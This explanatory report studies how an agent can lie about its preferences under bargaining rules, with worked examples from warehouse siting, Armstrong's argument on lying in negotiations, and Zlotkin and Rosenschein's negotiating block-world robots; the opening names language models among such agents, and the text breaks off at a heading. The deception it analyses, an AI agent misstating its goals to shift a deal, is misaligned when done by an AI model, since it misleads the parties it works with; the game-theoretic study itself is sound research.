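# Can deception steer cooperating agents with different goals to Pareto optima that favour the deceiver?

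## Agreements between agents with different goals, and lies about preferences

Strategic misrepresentation means lying about one's own preferences to get a better deal from a joint decision. The agents may be people, firms, robots or language models. They have different goals but can gain by acting together, and they decide what to do through an agreed procedure that uses their stated preferences. An agent that lies about its preferences may pull the outcome toward its own goal. Sometimes the lie also makes the outcome inefficient, so that a different outcome would have been better for everyone. But a lie might instead leave the deal as efficient as before and change only who gets how much. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no agent can do better without another doing worse, and this report asks whether deception can steer cooperating agents to a Pareto optimum that favours the deceiver.

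### Cooperation without a common goal

Agents in this setting can cooperate without sharing a goal or caring about each other's goals. They accept a common rule because each does better with an agreement than without one, but each would prefer a different agreement. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which began the mathematical theory of bargaining, describes two people with a chance "to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". They have something to argue about only because there is more than one way to collaborate.

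Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each good has a utility for each of them, which is a number for how much he values it. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. An even chance of two outcomes is worth the average of their utilities, so the numbers express how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, as well as which one he prefers.

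In Nash's recommended trade, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and gets goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and gets 9, a gain of 5. If Bill instead kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. If Bill gave up the ball but Jack kept the knife, Bill would gain 6 and Jack 7.

Each of these three trades is a Pareto optimum, an outcome from which no agent can do better unless another does worse, so Bill and Jack cannot choose among them on efficiency alone. On a graph with Bill's gain on one axis and Jack's on the other, the Pareto optima form the upper right-hand edge of the possible outcomes, called the Pareto frontier. Any move along this edge that helps one of them hurts the other. All three trades beat the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets without a deal. Roth (1977), in *Individual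 Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. For Bill and Jack, it means keeping what they have, a gain of zero for both.

### Why agents need a rule at all

Sensible agents that each respond to what the other does often fail to reach the Pareto frontier. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Both agents may still be able to gain by changing their choices together.

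Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a game-theoretic study of compromise between agents with different values, gives a numerical example. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goal. Alice's goal yields one unit of utility per unit spent. Bob's has diminishing returns for each contributor, so the first units each person spends on it add the most utility. If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by shifting resources to the other's goal while the other's spending stays the same. Both would do better if each spent about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which would give Alice 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. They need a deal that binds both of them to reach this outcome, and the selfish equilibrium becomes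 the disagreement point from which they bargain.

Temptation can have the same effect even when the agents already work together. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study two agents who travel through a network to different targets. The agents lose less time at certain points, such as a gate that someone has to open, if they pass them together. In one example, the equilibrium that is quickest for the second agent sends both on a detour. A shorter shared route would bring both to their targets sooner, but it is not an equilibrium because it passes a point where the first agent would do better to leave early.

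In Shedlezki and Agmon's model, agents who cooperate can still disagree about which equilibrium to choose. Some networks have two equilibria that are faster for both agents than travelling alone, but one is faster for the first agent and the other for the second. Shedlezki and Agmon leave the choice between them to bargaining theory.

### Four ways to choose a point on the frontier

A bargaining solution is a formula that takes the set of possible outcomes and the disagreement point and returns one outcome. Let u1 and u2 be the two agents' utilities, and d1 and d2 their utilities at the disagreement point. Let a1 and a2 be the most that each agent can get from any agreement that leaves neither below its disagreement utility. Most of what follows concerns four solutions.

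| Solution | Formula | Outcome on 2u1 + u2 = 12, with d = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2) | (3, 6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the frontier point where (u1 − d1)/(a1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(a2 − d2) | (3, 6) |
| Egalitarian | the frontier point where u1 − d1 = u2 − d2 | (4, 4) |
| Utilitarian | maximise u1 + u2 | (0, 12) |

The right-hand column applies all four to the same frontier, the straight line 2u1 + u2 = 12 between (6, 0) and (0, 12). On this line agent 2 gains two units for every unit that agent 1 gives up. The Nash solution maximises u1 × (12 − 2u1), which peaks at 18 when u1 = 3, giving (3, 6). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is 6 for agent 1 and 12 for agent 2. Here that fraction is half, so the result is also (3, 6). Equal gains require 3u1 = 12, which gives (4, 4). The utilitarian sum is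 12 − u1, which is largest when agent 1 gets nothing and so has no reason to sign. All four solutions are Pareto optimal, but agent 2 gets between 4 and 12 depending on the formula.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide there only because the frontier is a straight line. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives an example whose frontier has a corner: agent 1 can get at most 1, agent 2 can get at most 1 − u1/2, and the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.73, 0.63). Each agent could gain at most 0.8. The Nash solution gives agent 1 all of that gain and agent 2 half of it, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are both "balanced", in that the first gives the agents equal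 fractions of their maximum possible gains and the second gives them equal gains.

Nash derived the product in his formula from four conditions. He required that the outcome be Pareto optimal, that a symmetric problem give both agents the same utility, that the units of utility make no difference, and that removing options nobody would have chosen leave the choice unchanged. If the two utilities are rescaled so that the available point with the largest product is (1, 1), no available point can have a sum above 2, because some gamble between such a point and (1, 1) would have a product larger than 1. We can then add imaginary outcomes until the set is a square, symmetric between the agents, with one side along the line u1 + u2 = 2. In this enlarged problem, symmetry and Pareto optimality force the answer (1, 1). Since that point was available in the original problem, the fourth condition implies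 that removing the imaginary outcomes doesn't change the answer. Roth later showed that the same formula follows if Pareto optimality is replaced by individual rationality, which requires roughly that the deal be worth each agent's while.

Of the four formulas, only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy the condition about units. Kapeller and Steinerberger remark that if two people share a cake, it should not matter whether one of them weighs it in kilograms or in pounds. Doubling all of agent 1's numbers in the example changes nothing about what agent 1 wants, but it changes the egalitarian outcome. The frontier becomes u1 + u2 = 12, and equal gains now mean (6, 6), which is (3, 6) in the old units instead of (4, 4). The utilitarian solution also fails, because the sum of utilities becomes the same all along the frontier.

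Adding or equating utilities therefore makes sense only if the two agents' utilities share a unit. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a basic divide in bargaining theory between the view that utilities are numbers that can't be compared across people and the view that they measure something like willingness to pay. In the travel problem of Shedlezki and Agmon, the common unit is time saved. Without a common unit, somebody has to supply a conversion rate for the egalitarian and utilitarian formulas, and an agent could also lie about the scale of its utility.

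The choice of formula matters more in some cases than in others. On the frontier 2u1 + u2 = 12, it determines whether agent 1 gets 4 or 0. In Shedlezki and Agmon's simulations of their travel problem on grid maps, the different ways of choosing among equilibria gave each agent nearly identical travel times.

### Where lies come in

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, which leaves little to lie about. Jack knows that the pen is worth 10 to Bill, so Bill cannot convince him otherwise. Without this assumption, the obvious source for the numbers in the table of goods is Bill and Jack themselves.

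An agreement rule is the fixed procedure that turns the agents' reports into a joint outcome. It may be one of the four formulas, a procedure for dividing goods, or a search for an equilibrium. The rule uses the reports to select among the many Pareto optima. If everyone tells the truth, the result is the truthful agreement, which is the baseline for measuring what a lie gains or loses. A misreport is a deliberately false statement made to change the outcome. The agent that makes it is the deceiver, and an agent that reports truthfully is an honest party. Both sides may lie at once. Theorists study this as a distortion game, in which each agent chooses what preferences to report and the rule then runs on the reports.

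An agent has three different things to lie about:

- **Which outcomes it prefers.** Bill might claim that he would rather have the hat than the pen. The order itself is false.
- **How strongly it prefers them.** A negotiator might rank three plans truthfully and yet present the middle one as hardly better than the worst, when in fact it is nearly as good as the best. A rule that used only rankings would never notice, but all four formulas above use the numbers.
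- **What it gets without a deal.** Jack might invent a neighbour who has offered him a fine price for the pen. His tastes are as he states them, and the false part is the disagreement point, which enters the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian formulas directly.

In judging the result, it matters most whether an outcome is optimal for the reported preferences or for the true ones. A rule that always returns a Pareto optimum does so for the preferences it receives. Suppose Bill claims that the book is worth 20 to him, and he ends up giving the whip, ball and bat for the pen and the toy. This trade is Pareto optimal for the reported preferences but not for the true ones, because Bill truly gains 8 and Jack 3, while the trade that Nash recommends would give them 12 and 5. If Bill instead made Nash's trade but kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which is Pareto optimal for the true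 preferences. If a lie had brought this about, Jack would have gained one unit less than under Nash's trade, but the outcome would still be Pareto optimal. From here on, "Pareto optimal" refers to true preferences unless the text says "reported".

A rule is strategyproof if no agent can ever gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever they are and whatever the others report. A rule that always imposes the same outcome is strategyproof, but that outcome doesn't depend on what the agents want. Rules that do respond to the reports differ in how much scope they leave for deception. Whether a deceiver could ever choose freely among all admissible outcomes is a separate question.

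Four questions allow a comparison between settings as unlike as a house sale and a pair of delivery robots:

1. What would the rule have given if everyone had been honest?
2. What does it give after the lie, to the deceiver and to the honest party?
3. Is that outcome Pareto optimal for the true preferences?
4. What limits the deceiver?

The fourth question has the widest range of possible answers. The limit may come from the formula itself, from what the honest party already knows, from the risk that an exaggerated claim prevents any deal, or from the other side lying too.

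## Two agents choosing one shared state

Two firms, A and B, plan to build a shared warehouse along a straight road ten kilometres long. A wants it at kilometre 4 and B at kilometre 8. Each firm cares only about how far the warehouse is from its own goal, and each would rather have it anywhere on the road than not at all. If the warehouse stood outside the stretch from kilometre 4 to kilometre 8, moving it closer to that stretch would help both firms. Within the stretch, any move that helps one firm hurts the other, so every point from 4 to 8 is Pareto optimal.

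Suppose the firms agree to build at the average of the goals they report. If both report honestly, they build at kilometre 6, 2 km from each goal. If A reports 0 while B honestly reports 8, they build at kilometre 4, which is A's true goal and 4 km from B's. The lie moves the site 2 km closer to A's goal and 2 km farther from B's, so the total distance is still 4 km and the outcome is still a Pareto optimum.

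A can calculate this lie. If the deceiver's goal is g and the other agent reports h, a report of 2g − h puts the average at g. For A, this report is 2 × 4 − 8 = 0, the lowest position on the road. If B lies alone, it would have to report 12 to bring the average to 8, but it can report at most 10, which puts the warehouse at kilometre 7. The range of permitted reports therefore limits how far a deceiver can move the outcome, as it also can when agents divide goods.

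A can also manipulate a rule designed for fairness. Suppose the firms agree to make the larger of their two distances as small as possible. With two agents, this means building at the midpoint of the reported goals, which is their average, so A can tell the same lie with the same result. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, study rules for placing a public facility, such as a library, on a street. With any number of agents, the point that minimises the largest distance is halfway between the two outermost goals, and they observe that this rule is not strategyproof.

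### A median that removes the incentive to lie

Suppose instead that the firms build at the median (the middle value) of the two reported goals and a fixed point at kilometre 5. With honest reports of 4 and 8, the median is 5. A wants a lower number, but any report below 5 leaves the median at 5, and any report above 5 raises it. B wants a higher number, but changing its report can likewise only leave the median at 5 or lower it. Neither firm can gain by lying, and the same reasoning works for every pair of goals.

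Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that choose a point on a line using only the agents' reported favourites. He assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning that each agent has one favourite point and, on either side of it, prefers closer points to further ones. He proved that a rule which ignores which agent made which report is strategyproof and always Pareto optimal only if it chooses the median of the reports and some fixed points, with one fewer fixed point than there are agents. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes the fixed points as the votes of "phantom voters".

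With two agents, the median rule needs one fixed point, and its position determines how the rule divides the benefit. A fixed point at 0 always puts the warehouse at the lower of the two goals, and one at 10 always puts it at the higher. With the fixed point at 5, the warehouse is 1 km from A's goal and 3 km from B's. The median rule removes the incentive to lie about goals, but B still has a reason to argue for a different fixed point before the firms adopt the rule.

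The firms also give up some fairness. The larger distance is 3 km at kilometre 5, but would be 2 km at the midpoint. If the goals were 8 and 10, the median would be 8 and the larger distance 2 km, twice the 1 km at the midpoint. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can always keep the larger distance below twice the optimum, and that the best guarantee for a randomised strategyproof rule is 1.5 times the optimum.

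One lottery that achieves this picks the midpoint with probability one half and each reported goal with probability one quarter. If A reports 2 instead of 4, the midpoint moves from 6 to 5, which is 1 km closer to A's true goal. But when the lottery picks A's report, the warehouse is 2 km from A's true goal instead of at it. The midpoint is picked twice as often as A's report, so the two effects cancel and A's expected distance from the warehouse stays the same.

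### When both agents lie

If B also lies under the averaging rule, A reports 0, B reports 10, and the warehouse goes to kilometre 5. This is a Nash equilibrium because A wants a lower average but already reports the lowest number on the road, and B wants a higher average but already reports the highest. Compared with the truthful agreement, the warehouse is 1 km closer to A's goal and 1 km further from B's. A gains because its goal is nearer the middle of the road. If the goals were 2 and 6, the truthful agreement would be 4, mutual lying would still lead to 5, and the firm with the higher goal would gain.

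Kilometre 5 is also what the median rule gives when both firms are honest. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003; journal version 2005) proves that the equilibrium result under the average rule always matches the honest result under the median rule. In equilibrium, every agent whose goal lies below the result must report the lowest number allowed, since otherwise it could pull the result closer to its goal by reporting a lower one. For the same reason, every agent whose goal lies above the result must report the highest number allowed. Only an agent whose goal is exactly at the result can report something in between. Only one result meets all these conditions.

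In Renault and Trannoy's example, four agents with equal weight have goals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two report 0 and two report 1, so the average is 0.5. This is the median of the four goals taken together with three fixed points, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which are the averages when one, two or three agents report 1 and the rest report 0. On the road, the corresponding fixed point is 5, the average of 0 and 10. If B's report counted for 70% of a weighted average, the fixed point would be 7, and the warehouse would go there if both agents lied.

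Some tax systems use weighted averages of this kind. Renault and Trannoy describe the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Saskatchewan, where households may choose whether their property taxes fund public schools or a separate school board. The public schools' share of the money is then an average of the households' choices, weighted by the tax each pays. A household that wants a roughly even split overall, but expects the others to favour the public schools too much, does best to send all its tax to the separate board.

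*An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura, 2008) extends the result beyond averages to any rule that depends only on the reported goals, treats agents alike, can reach every point, responds smoothly to the reports and gives a higher result whenever any agent reports a higher goal. Suppose the rule squares the firms' reports, averages the squares and takes the square root. Honest reports of 4 and 8 give about 6.3. The equilibrium reports are again 0 and 10, which give about 7.1. This rule favours B when both firms lie, because it then behaves like a median with its fixed point at 7.1. The shape of the formula between the end points affects what honest agents get, but does not affect the result once everyone lies.

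Renault and Trannoy's account of averaging with lies assumes that the agents know each other's tastes, while under the median rule an agent can honestly report its goal without knowing anything about the others. But the median rule, unlike averaging, can have an equilibrium that both agents like less than the honest outcome. Suppose the goals are 6 and 8, the fixed point is 5, and both firms report 5 because each expects the other to do so. The warehouse goes to 5, and neither firm can change that alone, since the fixed point and the other firm's report are both 5. Both firms would prefer 6, which honest reports would have given them. With averaging, the only equilibrium outcome for these goals is 6. Rollmann draws the same contrast between the two rules in *Voting over Resource Allocation*.

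Neither firm has a good reason to report 5 in that example, since an honest report could never hurt it. But Yamamura, and Núñez and Xefteris (2017) in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, cite laboratory experiments in which many people misreported under strategyproof rules. Agents may therefore misreport even when the rule guarantees that they can't gain from it.

### A deceiver that guesses wrong

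A needed to know B's goal to choose the right lie. If B's goal had been 6 instead of 8, A's report of 0 would have put the warehouse at 3, outside the Pareto optimal range from 4 to 6. The warehouse would have been 1 km from A's goal, the same distance as if A had been honest, and 3 km from B's goal instead of 1.

Mistakes become harder to avoid in two dimensions. Suppose the agents can choose any point in a plane, and the rule averages their reported goals. The honest party's goal is (0, 0) and the deceiver's is (4, 0). The Pareto optima are the points on the segment between the two goals, because from any other point, moving to the nearest point on the segment brings both agents closer to their goals. The truthful agreement is (2, 0), which is 2 units from each goal.

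The deceiver wrongly believes that the honest party's goal is (0, 2), so it reports (8, −2) to bring the average to (4, 0). The honest party reports (0, 0), and the result is (4, −1). This is 1 unit from the deceiver's goal, compared with 2 units if it had been honest, and about 4.1 units from the honest party's goal. The result is no longer Pareto optimal, since (3.5, 0) is closer to both goals, at distances of 0.5 and 3.5. If the deceiver had known the true goal, it would have reported (8, 0) and reached its own goal exactly.

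When the deceiver lies, the result is always half as far from its goal as its guess is from the other agent's true goal. When it is honest, the result is half the distance between the two true goals away. Lying therefore benefits the deceiver whenever the error in its guess is smaller than the disagreement between the agents, as in this example, where the error was 2 and the disagreement 4. But a profitable lie leads to a Pareto optimum only if the guess lies on the straight line between the two true goals. On the road, any guess that understates the disagreement meets this condition. In the plane, a guess even slightly to one side of the line fails it, so a deceiver that doesn't know the other agent's goal will usually gain by lying but reach a state that could be better for both agents.

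Moulin's remedy does not extend easily to the plane either. An obvious extension takes the median of each coordinate separately. Neither agent can gain by lying under this rule, but it can leave both worse off than necessary. Suppose the goals are (0, 0) and (4, 4) and the fixed point is (4, 0). The median of the first coordinates is 4 and that of the second is 0, so the rule chooses (4, 0), which is 4 units from both goals. Both agents would be better off at the midpoint (2, 2), which is about 2.8 units from each goal. Moulin called an extension to two dimensions a "difficult but motivating goal".

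### Armstrong's argument about all bargaining rules

The researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in a blog post, *Lying in negotiations*, that a liar can exploit any bargaining solution if they know the honest player's utility. Once the two players have agreed on a rule, the liar can get any outcome that the rule would choose for the honest player and some possible partner. To do so, the liar pretends to be that partner. Armstrong concludes that by agreeing on a rule, the honest player has only settled the set of outcomes from which the liar will choose.

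On the road, suppose B honestly reports its goal of 8. The other report can be anything from 0 to 10, so the admissible outcomes are the averages from 4 to 9. A liar whose goal is in that range can get it exactly, but one whose goal is 2 can get no closer than 4.

The argument also applies to the median rule with its fixed point at 5, where the admissible outcomes are the points from 5 to 8. A can get any of these, but it prefers 5, which it gets by being honest. An agent that can choose freely from a set of outcomes may therefore still gain nothing by lying. Armstrong illustrates this with random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one player to decide alone. A liar can choose what happens if it wins the lottery, but it would choose its true favourite, which it would also get by being honest.

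In economics, an agent's "option set" is the set of outcomes it can reach by changing its report while the others' reports stay the same. *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* (Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton, 2012) uses option sets to study choices of a location. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gives an agent its favourite outcome in its option set. The median rule meets this condition, but the averaging rule does not.

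Armstrong's argument also suggests that a well-informed liar who can choose any admissible outcome will end up at a Pareto optimum, except perhaps when outcomes tie for the liar. He says that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the admissible outcomes are those that both players prefer to the disagreement point. Without ties, if the liar picked an admissible outcome that was not Pareto optimal, some other outcome would be better for the liar and no worse for the honest player. That outcome would also be admissible, so the liar would have picked it instead.

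But the argument depends on strong assumptions, and the examples above show what happens when some of them fail. In the plane, a deceiver that misjudged the honest party's goal missed its own goal. In the road example, A got 5 instead of 4 when both firms lied, and when A's goal was 2, the report it needed was beyond the end of the road. Armstrong also assumes that the honest party cannot check the liar's claim and correct for it.

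### The impossibility theorems

Armstrong adds that the only strategyproof bargaining solutions seem to be variants of random dictatorship, which offer little gain from trade. Voting theory has two related theorems, both for cases where at least three outcomes can win and agents may rank them in any order. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategyproof rule without chance must be a dictatorship, in which one agent's favourite always wins. In 1977 Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a random dictatorship if it never picks an outcome when everyone prefers another.

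These theorems support Armstrong's guess for agents that might want anything. Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not by itself show whether the guess holds for bargaining solutions, which also use the strength of preferences. The guess is wrong for the road, where the median rule is strategyproof, Pareto optimal and not a dictatorship. This is possible because single-peaked preferences exclude many rankings. For example, a firm whose goal is kilometre 4 cannot prefer kilometre 10 to kilometre 6. Moulin presents his theorem as a way to escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by restricting preferences in this way.

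How much a random dictatorship wastes depends on how the agents feel about risk. If A and B toss a coin for the right to choose, the warehouse goes to kilometre 4 or 8, and each firm's expected distance is 2 km, the same as under the truthful average. Firms that care only about expected distance are therefore no worse off. But if a firm's loss is the square of its distance, being 4 km away is four times as bad as being 2 km away. Each firm then loses 4 with the warehouse at kilometre 6, but an average of 8 with the coin toss (0 half the time and 16 the other half), so both would rather build at kilometre 6.

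### Four remedies

One of the four ways Armstrong lists to deal with liars is to use only rules that are hard to exploit. He calls this the "counsel of despair" because it gives up most of the gains from trade. That overstates the loss on the road, where the median rule gives up none of the gains, though it divides them less equally than the honest average would. His description fits the plane better, where the coordinate medians sent both agents to a point that neither wanted.

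Another remedy is to find out what the other player really values by inspecting its code, history or reactions, and perhaps to refuse deals with anyone who makes this difficult. If B can establish that A's goal is 4, it will not believe A's report of 0. This remedy addresses the cause of the problem, but it requires evidence about goals that a deceiver has good reason to hide.

An honest player can also hide its own utility. Armstrong says only that it is unclear how exploitable a rule is when neither side knows the other's preferences. Under the averaging rule, a player can still gain by lying. Suppose A's goal is at 4, and A thinks B's goal is equally likely to be 6 or 10. If A is honest, the warehouse goes to 5 or 7, which is 1 or 3 km from A's goal. If A reports 0, as it would if it knew B's goal was 8, the warehouse goes to 3 or 5, both 1 km away. Lying therefore cuts A's average distance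 from 2 km to 1 km, although the result is not Pareto optimal if B's goal is 6.

This pattern holds for any deceiver that can report any number and wants to minimise the squared distance between the shared state and its own goal. Its best lie treats the average of the other agent's possible goals as if it were the true goal. Compared with honesty, the lie reduces the expected squared distance by a quarter of the squared distance between that average and the deceiver's goal, which is 4² / 4 = 4 in the example. Hiding one's goal therefore removes the incentive to lie only if the deceiver cannot tell on which side of its own goal the other's is likely to be. In the plane, the honest agent ended up slightly further from its hidden goal than if the deceiver had known it, and the deceiver still gained from lying.

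Armstrong's remaining remedy is to have each player make many deals with different people, so that a lie that works against one partner may fail against another. Suppose A must give the same report to four partners, with goals at 0, 2, 6 and 8, and build one warehouse with each. The ideal lies would be 8, 6, 2 and 0, which average to A's true goal of 4. If A's loss from each warehouse is the square of its distance from that goal, A's best single report is the truth. But if all the partners' goals were between 6 and 8, a low report would help A with all of them. The remedy works when the partners' goals lie on both sides of the deceiver's. One reader of Armstrong's post adds that many bargains are repeated, so liars who too often exploit their partners face scepticism or damage to their reputation.

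### Bargaining from directions

Bargaining solutions that use utilities invite lies about how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, propose a rule that does not use this information. A mediator starts from some provisional outcome and learns two things about each agent: its most preferred outcome, and the direction in which it would most like to move from the current one. The mediator gives each direction a weight equal to the agent's distance from its preferred outcome, adds up the weighted directions and takes a small step. For two agents with stated goals g1 and g2, the step from a point x is

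new x = x + α × (|x − g1| × d1 + |x − g2| × d2),

where d1 and d2 are the preferred directions, each of length 1, and α sets the size of the step. The mediator repeats this until the pulls cancel.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the result does not change if an agent's utilities are stretched or compressed in any way that preserves its order of preference. In their example, two agents choose a point from 0 to 1, with costs of x² and (x − 1)² and a disagreement cost of 1 each. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both 0.5. If the agent whose goal is 0 claims that its cost is x instead of x², small departures from its goal look more serious. The Nash solution then moves towards that goal, to about 0.42, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about 0.38. The direction rule still gives 0.5, because the agent still wants to move towards 0.

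The researchers also simulated ten agents arranging themselves in a plane. Exaggerating the costs of half the agents shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in that half's favour, but the direction rule kept the arrangement balanced.

The theorem does not cover a different kind of lie, in which an agent reports a false goal. If an agent cares only about distance, multiplying its direction by its distance gives the arrow from the current point to its stated goal. These arrows cancel at the average of the stated goals, so on the road the direction rule gives the same results as averaging. With honest reports, it settles at 6. Suppose A claims that its goal is 0, and the mediator starts at 7 with a step size of 0.25. A's arrow is −7 and B's is +1, so the mediator moves by 0.25 × (−6) to 5.5. The next steps lead to 4.75 and 4.375, and the process converges on 4, A's true goal. In the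 plane, the false report of (8, −2) again leads to (4, −1). Asking the agents only which of two points they prefer, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, would not prevent this lie, because A could answer every question as if its goal were 0.

Gupta and colleagues also consider a simpler rule that gives every direction the same weight. If the mediator starts between the two goals, the directions are opposite and cancel, so it stays where it started. If it starts outside that range, both agents pull it inwards, and with small steps it stops at the nearer goal. On a line, this rule is therefore Moulin's median, with the starting point as the fixed point, and an agent gains nothing by reporting a false goal. Gupta and colleagues reject the rule as unfair because an arbitrary starting point may heavily favour one agent. Their weights make the result fair between honest agents wherever the mediator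 starts, but they also give an agent a stronger pull the further away it claims its goal to be.

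## Robots that misstate their goals or tasks

The two firms on the road disagreed only about where to put the warehouse. Robots that plan together also have to decide who does the work, so a robot may lie about its goal to reduce its share, even if honesty would have brought about exactly the state it wants.

The computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied such lies in a series of papers from 1989 to 1996. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes the practical problem as one of setting standards. Several companies build agents that will have to make deals with each other, for example about sharing the load on their telephone networks. The companies choose a negotiation procedure together, and then each programs its own agent. If a dishonest agent would do better under that procedure,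 a company has a reason to build one.

### How the robots divide the work

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, also 1996) sets out a theory for robots whose goals are to change the world around them. In a State Oriented Domain, a goal is a set of world states, any of which satisfies the robot. Actions can have side effects, so one robot may help or hinder the other by accident.

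A joint plan takes the world from its present state to a new one and gives each robot a role with a cost. Both robots can play either role equally well, so they can draw lots for the roles and choose the odds. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also assume that the robots keep their commitments, measure utility in a common unit, cannot pay each other and treat each deal as a one-off.

A robot's stand-alone cost is the minimum cost of reaching its goal if the other robot were not there. The worth of the goal is the highest cost the robot is willing to bear to reach it. The robot's utility from a deal that achieves the goal is the worth minus the expected cost of its role in the deal. Examples that specify no separate worth use the stand-alone cost as the worth.

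The agreement rule maximises the product of the two utilities, as in the Nash solution. When the robots draw lots for the roles, every unit of work that one avoids falls on the other, so the product is largest when both gain the same amount. If the goals have worths w1 and w2 and the joint plan costs T in total, the expected work of robot 1 is

(T + w1 − w2) / 2,

provided that this lies between the costs of the two roles. A robot that understates its worth by one unit therefore saves itself half a unit of work.

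Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, describe how agents can reach such a deal by bargaining. Each agent opens with the offer that is best for itself. After each round, it divides what it would lose by accepting the other's offer by what it would lose if the talks failed. The agent with the smaller ratio has more reason to avoid failure, so it makes the next concession. This procedure leads to the deal with the largest product, but agents can follow it only if they know each other's goals. If they don't, they first have to declare their own goals, and they can lie about them.

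The examples for State Oriented Domains use blocks on a table with a few slots. Picking up a block is one operation, putting it down is another, and a robot can hold only one block at a time. Suppose a white block is in slot 1 and a black block is in slot 2. One robot wants the white block alone in slot 2, and the other wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either robot alone would need four operations, because it would have to move the other block out of the way first. Together, each robot lifts one block and puts it in the slot the other block left, which takes two operations per robot. This encounter is cooperative, because both robots do better than they would alone.

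Suppose instead that each robot wants its block in the other slot, but on top of another block. Alone, either robot could put its block on top of the other's in 2 operations. Satisfying both goals means bringing in two grey blocks as bases, which takes 8 operations, divided into a role of 2 and a role of 6. This is a compromise encounter, in which both robots would rather be alone but may still prefer a deal to leaving the blocks as they are. In such a deal, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein put it, "the more you are willing to pay, the more you will have to pay". If the goals are worth 3 and 6, for example, the formula gives expected work of 2.5 and 5.5, so each robot gains 0.5.

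In a conflict encounter, no plan that achieves both goals is worthwhile for both robots, either because no state satisfies both goals or because reaching such a state would take too much work. The robots can still toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue.

### A looser goal

In the main example of a lie, robot A wants the black block on a grey block that stands on the table in slot 2. Robot B wants the white block on a grey block that stands on the table in slot 1. The costs in the example are consistent with a three-slot table where the black block starts in slot 1, the white block in slot 2 and a stack of two grey blocks in slot 3.

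Either robot would need 8 operations alone, and the two together also need 8. One robot lifts the black block and holds it while the other moves the white block and the two grey ones into place. The first robot then puts the black block on a grey one. The first robot's role takes 2 operations and the other's takes 6. If both robots are honest, they toss a fair coin for the roles, so each expects to do 4 operations, 4 fewer than it would need alone.

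Now suppose A claims that it only wants the black block on top of any block in slot 2. It could achieve this alone at a cost of 2 by putting the black block on the white one. The claimed goal is worth 2 to A, so A can refuse any role that costs more. The only possible deal gives A the role that costs 2 and B the role that costs 6. A appears to gain nothing, but its true goal is worth 8, so it gains 6. B gains 2.

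A still gets what it wants because of B's goal. B needs the white block on a grey one in slot 1, which leaves only the other grey block for the black one to stand on in slot 2. The only state that satisfies both B's true goal and A's false one therefore also satisfies A's true goal. The robots carry out the same plan as before at the same total cost, and their gains still add up to 8. Achieving only one goal would give them less than 8 in total, because that goal is worth 8 and the work costs something. The outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, and the lie has only moved 2 units from B to A.

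The cost of the easier role limits what A can gain. If A claimed a worth below 2, it would have to refuse even that role, and the robots could not make a deal.

A could also pretend that it wants slot 3 empty and nothing on the black block, which it could achieve alone at a cost of 4. A would again take the role that costs 2, so both robots would appear to gain 2, but A would really gain 6, as before. This lie is riskier because, with the blocks laid out as above, the robots could satisfy A's claimed goal and B's goal at the same cost by putting the black block on the white one in slot 1. A would then have worked without achieving its real goal.

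A lie is therefore useful only if the false goal looks easier to reach than the true one and the resulting plan ends in a state that satisfies the liar's true goal. It isn't enough for some states to satisfy both goals, because the robots might choose a plan that ends in a state satisfying only the false one.

To meet these conditions, A needs to know what B wants. If B's goal had not required moving the white block, the easiest way to satisfy the looser goal A claimed would have been to put the black block on the white one, and A would have missed its true goal. But lying is hard to prevent when the liar does know the other's goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct a procedure for State Oriented Domains that makes honesty the best policy when goals are private.

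### Shifting a coin toss

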